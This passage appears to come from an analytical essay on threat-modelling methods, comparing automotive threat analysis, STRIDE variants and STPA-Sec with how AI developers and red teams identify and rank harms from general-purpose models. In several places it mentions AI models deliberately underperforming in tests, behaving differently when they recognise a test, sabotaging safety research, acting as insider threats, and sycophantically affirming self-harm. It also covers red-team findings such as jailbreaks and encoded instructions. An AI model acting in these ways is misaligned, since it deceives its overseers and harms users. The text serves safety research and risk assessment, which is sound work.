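Peterson objects that banks, hospitals and supply chains find it easier to start from assets, because more of the organisation can take part and the threats connect directly to business losses. Shostack agrees about the connection to losses. He also accepts that a consultant hired by senior managers may have to start from assets, since those managers often have no idea how their systems fit together. But he argues that the right starting point depends on who is doing the analysis, and that people who know the software should start there.

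Shostack also does not want analysts to list threats forever. He tells them to "go broad, not deep" and asks what thoroughness is worth. His argument supports a quick pass over the whole system much more than it supports exhaustive enumeration.

The argument is also weaker against ISO/SAE 21434 than against a bare list of valuables. Engineers using the standard define the item before they identify any assets, so they already have something like a diagram. Shostack's *Threat Modeling: What, Why, and How?* starts from "what are we working on" because a team ought to be able to answer that. But an AI developer can answer it for the tools, filters and user accounts around a model, and not nearly as well for the model itself.

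### Scanning for AI hazards without a diagram

Testers can use a taxonomy of AI harms in place of the missing diagram. They might list 15 kinds of harm down the side of a grid and four kinds of user across the top, then run at least one test in each of the 60 cells. As with STRIDE, a reviewer can see which cells are empty. The grid covers only harms that the taxonomy's writers thought of, and the list of threats in Annex 5 of UN Regulation No. 155 has the same limit. The grid also doesn't show how thoroughly each cell was tested.

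In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make a taxonomy part of a complete procedure. They criticize current red-teaming for not covering threats systematically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly criticizes developers' safety frameworks, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

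Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers work out which sequences of events could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor core, and estimate how likely and severe each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues note that car makers do something comparable, and cite as precedents the assurance levels in ISO/SAE 21434 and the threat analyses that companies carry out under UN Regulation No. 155. They do not apply the car standard to AI.

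In their version, assessors scan the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about subjects such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the access and surroundings that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the areas where harm finally occurs, such as public infrastructure. Each category divides into narrower levels, down to individual hazards.

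Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm the system could cause both by doing something well and by making mistakes. Existing catalogues can suggest entries. For instance, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques, includes phishing, which might lead assessors to list targeted phishing by AI under the aspect "knowledge of psychology".

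More thorough versions of the assessment include a matrix for checking how pairs of aspects interact. Checking pairs could still miss some threats, because advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system might together allow sophisticated attacks that no two of them would. There are too many combinations of three or more aspects to go through, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from known or imagined threats.

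Assessors estimate the risk of each scenario only after listing the scenarios, usually by splitting each one into steps. They might multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 1 in 1,000. Red-teaming results can inform these estimates. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that rate is partial evidence of how likely a misuser is to get past it. Assessors rate each scenario on a six-level severity scale and a nine-level likelihood scale, then use a table to convert the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. Each group of aspects takes the level of its highest-rated scenario, so a long list of mild scenarios cannot lower the level set by a serious one.

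Even this procedure isn't exhaustive. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and describe their method as sampling. Assessors must visit every aspect at the chosen level of detail, but within each one they rank pathways by a first impression of severity to decide which to analyse. This breadth means less depth on any single threat. When the paper appeared, its workbook was an early version in its first user tests, so it remains to be shown that assessors using it find serious risks that others miss.

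### The completeness claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has to be about the outcome, so a developer cannot just say that it tested a model with the best available techniques. Overlooking a threat is therefore a serious problem. Suppose a developer shows that a model cannot usefully help with phishing, writing malware or finding software flaws. This establishes that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk only if no other significant route to harm exists and the small remaining risks do not add up to a large one.

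Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show where such assumptions enter. Their template is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. The developer breaks the main claim into narrower ones until test results can support them. Each risk model combines a type of attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically skilled non-expert looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack, and measures the model's performance on them. At each split, a side-claim states that nothing important is missing:

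| What the developer splits up | What it must also claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk, into areas such as cyber and weapons | The list includes all major areas, and their combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessors, established hazard analyses |
| Cyberattacks, into conventional and novel | Together these cover every attack | None needed, since it is true by definition |
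| Conventional attacks, into risk models | The choice of risk models is justified | Risk modelling by outside authorities, external validation |
| Reasons a test could understate ability, into weak testing and deliberate underperformance | There are no other important reasons | None, an assumption |

The split into conventional and novel attacks is complete only because "novel" covers whatever the developer has not foreseen. Nobody can test for unforeseen attacks, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm may spread faster than monitors can react, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model it has released openly.

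One proposal for conventional attacks is to test at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, instead of testing everything. If the AI model fails at these, it will probably fail at harder ones. This saves a great deal of work, but the developer has to know which risk models are the easiest, which requires a broad survey of the possibilities. The inference also assumes that tasks are difficult for AI models in roughly the same order as for people, but Wisakanto and colleagues stress that AI abilities are uneven, with excellent performance in some areas and surprising failures in others.

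Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still described it as unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for a frontier AI system.

A partial remedy is to have someone else make a second list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends drawing up an independent set of risk pathways and comparing it with the developer's. DeepMind's argument depends on the theory that a model needs both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth to cause severe harm. A credible path that needs neither would weaken the whole case, however good the tests of those two abilities were. The paper also considers harm that develops across more than one model. For example, staff might rely too heavily on a current model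 and let safety measures decay, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit.

### Effort spent on threats that analysts discard

The main objection to listing threats first is the time spent on threats that turn out not to matter. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that even a tiny diagram produces at least 18 threats, and that many or most are not meaningful. If each of the 140 checks in the 42-element example took ten minutes, the pass would take over 23 hours, and if 100 of them led nowhere, the team would spend nearly 17 of those hours on threats it discards. Large systems take far longer. Shostack mentions a project in which four people spent several months diagramming the data flows of a big online service. Risk-first analysts would rather spend that time on the worst threats, and Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*,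 reports that eSTRIDE can produce twice as many high-priority threats in the same time.

Defenders of enumeration reply that a team learns something even when it discards a threat. The Microsoft post gives the example of a component that any program may call. An attacker gains nothing by impersonating a caller, because the component treats all callers alike. Once the team writes down that reason, it knows that giving some callers special rights would make the threat real. Similarly, Hernan and colleagues consider a data flow between an analysis program and its database, which seems safe because both are inside the same trust boundary. That reasoning may no longer hold if someone later moves the database to another machine. A team that never listed the threat would have nothing to prompt it to look again.

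The reply is stronger for ordinary software than for AI models. An engineer who knows how a component works can often dismiss a threat in a sentence, but someone testing a model usually has to run experiments. Kaur's figure is 299 attempts to rule out a 1% rate of harmful output, so the 60-cell grid would take 17,940 attempts. Automation can make them easier to run, but a developer that fills the grid by trying only a few prompts per cell will have very little evidence for discarding any of the threats in it.

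## The case for ranking harms before looking for attack paths

Companies have few security experts, and those experts have little time for each design. *Towards security threats that matter* (Tuma, Scandariato and colleagues, 2017) bases its case for risk-first analysis on that shortage. If experts judge the importance of harms before looking for attack paths, they spend less time on threats that nobody will act on.

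Suppose 20 of the 140 checks in the 42-element example would each uncover a serious threat, but the team has time for only 70 checks. Checking in random order, it can expect to find 10 of the 20 threats. With a perfect ranking, it would find all 20 and have time to spare. With a ranking no better than chance, it would still find about 10, minus whatever it could have found in the time it spent ranking. It would do much worse only if the ranking put serious threats at the bottom.

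### How eSTRIDE works

An eSTRIDE team draws a data flow diagram, as in STRIDE, but adds more detail to it. The analysts list the assets and give each one a high, medium or low priority for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They then mark where each high-priority asset starts and ends, what kind of channel carries it, and which protections they assume are already in place. To save time, they add these details only to the parts of the diagram that store or carry a high-priority asset.

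In the truck-update case, Tuma and colleagues rate only the integrity of the software as high. Altered software could cut the engine's power on a motorway, while a rival reading the software or a driver being unable to download it today would be a nuisance. The analysts follow the software from the manufacturer's server through a download service, the driver's app and the dongle to the control unit, rather than examining every element of the diagram.

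They also shorten STRIDE's table of threat types:

| Threat type | Property it endangers | If only integrity is high |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Integrity | Keep |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Drop |
| Denial of service | Availability | Drop |
| Repudiation | Accountability | Keep only if accountability is also high |
| Spoofing | Any of them | Keep, unless an existing protection prevents it |
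| Elevation of privilege | Any of them | Keep, unless an existing protection prevents it |

Spoofing and elevation of privilege stay because they can lead to almost anything, so analysts cannot tie them to a single property. Someone who impersonates the manufacturer's server can give the app altered software, and someone who gains administrator rights on the dongle can change whatever passes through it. Either attacker could also read the software or block it.

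Ranking harms first greatly reduces the number of checks. Suppose the route consists of one data store, four processes and the four data flows between them. STRIDE would require 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 39 checks on these nine elements. Dropping information disclosure and denial of service removes two checks per element, which leaves 21, and dropping repudiation removes one per process, which leaves 17. If the route is part of the 42-element diagram, the team does 17 checks instead of 140. At ten minutes each, that takes under three hours instead of more than 23. Ignoring everything off the route removes 101 checks, and the shorter table removes the other 22. A real team would save less, since it would probably have several high-priority assets and would need time to rate them.

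Keeping spoofing on the list also answers part of the case for enumeration. If the truck's software contains the dongles' shared WiFi password, a team that ignores confidentiality won't ask who can read the software, but it will ask how someone could impersonate an authorised phone to the dongle. The attacker would need the password, so the team should then ask where it could leak. That question can show the team that reading the software is a step towards altering it. However, the team finds this only if it traces the attack back far enough, and the shortened table contains no reminder to do so.

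Analysts can drop a spoofing threat if they assume a protection already deals with it. In the truck case, they might assume that a virtual private network (VPN) encrypts all traffic between the manufacturer's central systems and the app, and authenticates both sides. They could then skip the threat of someone impersonating the download service. They would still have to consider someone impersonating the dongle or the control unit, because the VPN does not extend that far. The assumption stays on the diagram, so a reviewer can see which threats to reopen if the manufacturer changes the VPN.

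For the threats that remain, the team works out attack scenarios and discusses whether they are feasible. It does not rank them afterwards because it has already decided what matters.

This approach assumes that serious threats lie near high-priority assets. Tuma and colleagues did not test that assumption, though they found nothing in their two case studies to contradict it. It could fail at the app store in their diagram. The truck's software never passes through the store, which only supplies the app. But a fake app placed there could alter the truck's software on the driver's phone. A team following the software would consider the store only if it asked where the app came from.

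### Starting from losses in STPA-Sec

Analysts can also start from the losses an organisation cannot accept, which may not correspond to any single asset. William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed this in *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (2013). Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use to analyse how accidents could happen.

Young and Leveson object to starting from threats because defenders do not control who attacks them or how, and attackers change their methods. Defenders have some control over how their own system behaves, though, and the set of losses they need to prevent changes slowly. Starting from losses also covers accidents, because a truck that loses power in traffic is equally dangerous whether the cause is an attacker or a programming error.

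STPA-Sec analysts name the losses first, then the states of the system that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they consider four ways it could be dangerous:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Someone gives it in the wrong circumstances.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
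- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Only then do they look for causes, including deliberate attacks.

Young and Leveson do not discuss the truck update, but it helps show how their method differs from eSTRIDE. The loss is death or injury, and the dangerous state is a truck without engine power in moving traffic. One command is the app's instruction to install new software. Installing even genuine software could be dangerous at the wrong time, such as when the truck is on a motorway. If the installation stops too soon, the control unit may be left with an incomplete program, and an attacker could cause this by jamming the WiFi.

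Jamming is a form of denial of service, a threat type the eSTRIDE team dropped because it gave availability a low priority. The team was thinking of a driver who has to wait for an update, not of an update that breaks off halfway. STPA-Sec analysts avoid this mistake because they do not decide in advance which types of threat can lead to which harm, but they have to understand how the system is controlled and go through every command. Sinha and colleagues cite a later variant, STPA-SafeSec, for the point that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its components is secure.

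STPA-Sec requires analysts to decide which losses are unacceptable, which is a coarse, two-level ranking. Analysts then search systematically within the unacceptable losses.

### Working backwards in AI red-teaming

Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, advises planning operations by starting from impacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack in terms of the attacker, the technique, the weakness and then the impact. They plan operations in the reverse order, which they consider more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques.

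They anticipate impacts by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do much more damage. Knowing what a model can do also rules out some tests. A large model may follow malicious instructions encoded in a format such as base64, while a small model may not understand the encoding. Testing the small model for that attack would probably waste time, as would checking whether the truck's software could leak if nobody minded it leaking.

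In one operation, the team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive than older ones, asked how criminals could use that, and settled on scams. They then worked out what a scammer would need besides the model. They connected the model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software and showed that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A team that started from a list of jailbreaks might have stopped after recording that the model agreed to help with a scam.

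The scam operation does not follow the advice exactly, because it began with an ability rather than a harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts may start from a catastrophe and ask how AI could enable it, or from an ability and ask what harm it could do, and effective threat modelling typically combines the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice on experience and do not compare it with operations the team planned differently.

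Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teams do too little threat modelling of any kind. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in cybersecurity. None of the AI papers reported a stage for planning before the exercise, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. All of them reported attacking an AI component, which none of the cybersecurity papers did. Published papers may not reflect what companies do internally, but they suggest that researchers often start attacking without doing this preparation.

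Red teams that look for attack paths before ranking harms can work on the wrong problem. Sinha and colleagues repeat a criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rates without asking what harm would follow, or whether a web search would turn up the same content. They recommend that a red team write down a specific threat model, build profiles of likely attackers from real intelligence, and focus on the vulnerabilities with the highest risk. They still accept speculative threat models, especially in research on new kinds of attack.

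The recommendation from Sinha and colleagues supports setting priorities early, but not quite in the way eSTRIDE does. They want teams to start from real attackers' goals and resources. This would favour common crimes over catastrophes that nobody has yet attempted, whereas developers' safety frameworks emphasise the catastrophes.

### How developers choose which harms to track

Frontier developers usually limit their safety frameworks to a few severe risks and handle other harms through separate policies. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, designed its framework to address risks in proportion to their severity. Other developers publish tests for deciding which risks to include.

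Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2026, has four criteria, and a risk has to meet all of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has five. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must also meet every one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, weighs several considerations instead. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The tests overlap a great deal:

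| Question | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is it? | Severe and large in scale | Severe | Catastrophic | High potential damage |
| Could it happen? | Credible, even if unlikely | Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path | Likely enough, and consistent with history |
| Does AI add to it? | More than existing tools do | Novel | Impossible now without general-purpose AI | AI has a clear role |
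| Is there time to react? | Instant or irreversible | Immediate or irreversible | Immediate or beyond remedy | Extra weight if early warning is hard |
| Can anyone test for it? | Not a criterion | Measurable | Testers can simulate it | Not a criterion |

ISO/SAE 21434 has no counterpart to the question of what AI adds. Engineers assessing the truck include a crash even if someone could cause the same crash by dropping a brick from a bridge. An AI developer needs to ask the question because its model can discuss almost every kind of harm, and most of those harms were possible before AI.

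Meta and OpenAI use their criteria as a filter. A harm that develops slowly over ten years fails Meta's speed criterion, however bad it would be, and Meta deals with it elsewhere. Testability is harder to defend as a way of ranking harms, because a harm is no less serious when nobody knows how to measure it. But the criterion is practical, since a red team can do little with a harm it can't test for.

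OpenAI has a second list for some of the harms that its filter removes. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "Research Categories", which could involve severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. They include nuclear and radiological risks, and models that deliberately underperform in tests, and OpenAI is developing threat models and evaluations for them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI applied the framework in August to a forthcoming model called Astra and could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

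### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic's February report covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", namely known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, has four matching thresholds, but it now describes the sabotage risk as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

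Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping the list short. It expects to develop better safeguards and analyses by concentrating on a few risks, and it expects some of that work to carry over to others. The second reason addresses the worry that a short list leaves other risks unaddressed. A filter that catches requests for help with biological weapons will not stop fraud, but methods for making such filters hard to evade might help with both.

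To compare risks, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. More often it reasons informally. Its treatment of sabotage shows how this can include a harm that matters mainly because it leads to others. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and sabotage by AI models would raise that to 3%, the expected damage from sabotage is half the catastrophe's original expected damage. That is enough to put sabotage on the list, even if the act itself, such as altering the results of safety research, hurts nobody at the time.

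Once Anthropic has chosen a harm, it looks more widely for paths to it. The February report assesses eight pathways for sabotage, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models, and interference with decisions inside governments. It also has a section for other pathways. One of the eight main claims about misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Ranking harms first therefore still requires analysts to show that their list of paths is complete, but only for a few harms.

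The ranking also affects where red teams direct their effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding at least as much as could be found by all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The goal covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared it complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with bug bounties for its biological weapons filters.

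### One harm through each procedure

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out threat scenarios that could cause them, and then identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to those scenarios. It prefers this order because outcomes are more stable than model abilities. A new model may be much better at programming than the last one, but a mass-casualty attack is still an outcome to prevent.

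The table traces one of Meta's cyber outcomes alongside the truck example from the TARA. The comparison is an analogy, since Meta does not base its method on ISO/SAE 21434.

| Step | Truck, using the TARA | AI model, using Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The engine loses power on a motorway and a car hits the truck | A cyberattack that AI has made easier or cheaper causes large-scale casualties or major financial loss |
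| Severity | Major, on a four-level scale | Catastrophic, otherwise out of scope |
| Threat | Someone replaces the engine software | AI contributes substantially to breaking into an organisation with typical defences, at much lower cost or in much less time |
| Means | Join the dongle's WiFi and send altered software | Abilities such as planning and carrying out an intrusion without help |
| Difficulty | 11 points, so feasibility is high | Performance in security exercises, compared with human experts |
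| Result | Risk value of 4 | High if the model reliably succeeds in realistic exercises |
| Response | Install only signed software | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

The TARA and Meta's procedure both separate a harm from how someone could cause it, and both give weight to the worst case. The TARA can rate a threat by its easiest attack path, and Meta rates a model's risk as high if deploying it could contribute substantially to any one of the threat scenarios.

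However, the TARA rates the attacker's effort, while Meta assesses how much the model contributes, so Meta may not count an attack that is already easy without AI. Meta also identifies abilities rather than an ordered series of steps, as the TARA does. Meta does not publish the full steps of its threat scenarios because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. This caution is understandable, but it prevents outside reviewers from checking whether Meta has missed an easier path to the same outcome.

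Meta saves effort by testing in stages. For the main cyber outcomes, it starts with simple exercises where a model must break into a single, lightly defended target. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise and passes if it succeeds once. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and doesn't need more realistic tests to settle the rating. If it scores at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests, such as attacking a network of several computers with standard defences.

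The first stage catches even unreliable models, because a model that succeeds in 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta therefore reserves the expensive tests for models that show some sign of danger. Staged testing does not depend on ranking harms first, but a good first stage is much easier to design for a few harms than for hundreds.

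A short list also allows deeper testing with the same number of attempts. Version 2 of Meta's framework has twelve threat scenarios. The 60-cell grid of harms and users in the case for enumeration took 17,940 attempts, at 299 per cell. If a developer divided those attempts among twelve scenarios, each would get 1,495. If none of a scenario's attempts produced harmful output, the developer could rule out a harmful-output rate above about 0.2% for that scenario, compared with 1% for each cell of the grid. But the developer would learn nothing about harms outside the twelve scenarios. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how well the developer chose the scenarios, and Meta acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every one.

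For loss of control, where people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, Meta treats two failures as the outcomes to prevent: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It starts from these failures rather than from a list of final harms because it considers many of the possible catastrophes impossible to foresee, but observes that many paths to them pass through the failure of the same few controls. Testers can then look for specific warning signs, such as a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. This works only for catastrophes that depend on one of those two controls failing.

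## The case that automotive threat analysis does not fit general-purpose models

Analysts need a description of what they are analysing, whether they rank harms first or list threats first. A TARA starts from a defined item, such as the truck's dongle and control unit, whose functions the engineers know. Nobody can define a general-purpose model in the same way. Its developer does not decide what people will use it for, and engineers can tell very little from a diagram of its layers about how it will respond to a request.

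Threat analysis does transfer between engineered systems. For example, *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) applies TARA results from car makers' networks to energy storage systems. But both have devices and connections that engineers can draw, and sceptics doubt that the method works on something without them, such as a general-purpose model.

### Khlaaf's argument about operating domains

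Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains the problem using a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so assessors must know which conditions it was designed for. General-purpose models have no such domain. In Khlaaf's view, this makes evaluating their risk "intractable", because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

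She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would describe the application, the people involved, the points where someone could interfere, the assets, and characteristics such as age or disability that make some people more likely to suffer harm. She lists 17 areas of application, from journalism to defence, and warns that a risk shared by several areas can have different sources and consequences in each.

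Khlaaf and West (2025) extend Khlaaf's earlier argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They maintain that engineers have no standard way to assure "general" safety, and that AI red teams probe for harmful outputs without a context in which to measure the harm. They accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations. But they object to AI developers deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and would leave that decision to democratic institutions. The engineer Chauncey Starr once proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and Khlaaf and West find no comparable figure for AI. Their objection to developers setting their own limits also applies to ISO/SAE 21434, which leaves the threshold for acceptable risk to the manufacturer.

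Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, also hold that every safety case should describe where the system will operate and under what constraints.

The argument is strongest for a hospital that wants to know whether a model can safely summarise patient records. It helps less with dangerous capabilities, because criminals will ignore the intended domain. An intruder could use a model declared only for office work to look for software flaws. Testers therefore have to search outside the declared domain, and assessing each intended use would not tell them where to look. In practice, developers limit the search by choosing a few severe harms instead of a few uses.

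### Comparing the terms

The table sets the car standard's terms beside their nearest equivalents for an AI model. The pairing is an analogy.

| Term | Truck | General-purpose model | Where the pair breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Dongle and control unit, with known functions and interfaces | The model, or a product built around it | The bare model has no fixed use, and its parts do not explain its behaviour |
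| Asset | Engine software | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), user data, safeguards | What misuse endangers is usually outside the product |
| Damage scenario | The engine loses power and a car hits the truck | A hospital's computers stop working | The pair mostly holds, but the harm can be much larger and reach anyone |
| Attack path | Join the dongle's WiFi and send altered software | Get past the model's refusals, obtain working code, break into the hospital | Many steps happen away from the model, which may contribute to only one |
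| Feasibility | The effort and resources an attacker needs | Uplift | Uplift depends on the user and on what else is available |
| Fix | Install only signed software | More training, filters, checks on accounts | Attacks succeed less often, but a similar input may still work |

The damage scenario carries over best because it doesn't refer to the vehicle's parts. The rating scale needs more work because it has only four levels and ends at "severe", so several simultaneous truck crashes would get the same rating as an epidemic.

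### Victim, instrument and source

In the truck case, the attacker compromises the vehicle, but someone can misuse an AI model without compromising it. If a user asks a model for help breaking into a hospital's network and it complies, the model is working as built. Nobody has stolen its weights, altered them or blocked access to it, so its confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Engineers who looked only for violations of those properties would record no threat.

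Khlaaf makes this point more generally, distinguishing security specialists, who protect a system from its environment, from safety engineers, who protect the environment from the system. She concludes that threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system could do, although it can form part of a wider safety assessment.

This somewhat exaggerates the difference for cars, because a TARA already considers harm to road users and misses only harm that occurs without a compromise. Some attacks on AI models also fit a TARA well. A thief who copies the weights violates their confidentiality, and a team could treat a safety filter as an asset and a jailbreak as an attack on its integrity. A TARA fits poorly when the model has no safeguards, or when they were never meant to stop the request.

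Sinha and colleagues observe that a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, is itself the adversary, and they compare it to an insider threat such as a disloyal employee. The feasibility factors in ISO/SAE 21434 fit this case poorly. A model that works on its developer's own systems may already have access and inside knowledge, so it would score few points on either factor. A TARA also assumes that someone wants to attack, whereas with a misaligned model the main uncertainty may be whether it would try. Testers would therefore have to measure the model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

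### From feasibility to uplift

Engineers can rate the feasibility of an attack on a truck from the path alone, by asking what the attacker would need. Uplift is a comparison. If p₁ is a user's chance of success with the model and p₀ is the chance without it, uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. These illustrative figures show how much depends on the user and the measure:

| User | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference |
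|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 8 points |
| Student | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 points |
| Expert | 90% | 92% | 1.02 | 2 points |

The novice gains most by ratio and the student by difference, so a team has to choose a measure before it can rank them.

Uplift also changes when the alternatives change. Suppose another company releases a similar model for free, and the novice's chance of success without the first model rises from 2% to 9%. The novice can still succeed 10% of the time with the first model, but that model's uplift drops from 8 points to 1. In a TARA, a new tool that anyone can download would raise the attack's feasibility or leave it the same. An AI developer could therefore report less uplift while the danger to the public grows.

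Results in recent experiments depend heavily on the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the production of a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone, a difference that chance easily explains. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

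Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested models of about the same generation on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The uplift therefore depended partly on how well people used the models, and more skilled users might have gained more.

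A model's feasibility ratings also become outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the same trial might now produce a different result. A truck's ratings can become outdated too, but usually because somebody discovers a new attack or a key leaks.

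In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, try to make uplift measurable by requiring a study to specify in advance who the users are, what they could do without the model, which attacks the study covers, how experts score the results and how large an effect counts. For biological weapons, for example, their "non-expert" has completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree. They also distinguish between help writing a new plan and help improving an existing one.

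Gupta and colleagues' own study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's in quality, but they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A red team that graded only the instructions would have reached a more alarming conclusion.

Even a single developer's policy can define the user in different ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework that sets its weapons threshold by uplift to a non-expert and its cyber threshold by uplift to a "moderately skilled actor". Researchers also disagree about method. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies in favour of describing what participants did, while Gupta and colleagues want statistical criteria set in advance. Both would define uplift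 from an explicit account of the threat, much as a TARA team writes a threat scenario before rating it.

### Abilities that nobody designed

Car engineers decide what a control unit should do before they build it. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. The developer discovers many of the model's abilities by testing, and some only after release.

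This makes defining the item circular, because a TARA team uses a list of functions to plan its search for attacks, and a red team can't write that list until it has searched. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. It cites OpenAI's failure in April 2025 to notice that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' self-harm.

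OpenAI now looks for signs of abilities whose consequences it cannot yet name. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model invents methods for predicting biological results. OpenAI grades accuracy and originality separately because it thinks scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". Such a test has no attack path, and its damage scenario is little more than a suspicion.

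Opacity makes it harder to generalise from a failure. Engineers assessing a power grid can draw its generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues observe that neural networks do not divide into parts in this way. Engineers who discover that the truck accepts altered software because it does not check signatures can find every other unit that lacks the check. When a model answers one odd request with dangerous advice, its developer often cannot tell which other requests would have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues reply that testers already deal with software whose code they cannot read. But somebody can usually read that code, whereas even a model's developer may be unable to explain its behaviour.

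Unknown abilities and opacity especially limit element-by-element methods such as STRIDE, because analysts have no elements to go through inside the model. Analysts can still start from harms, but they will miss paths that depend on abilities they do not know the model has.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch individually

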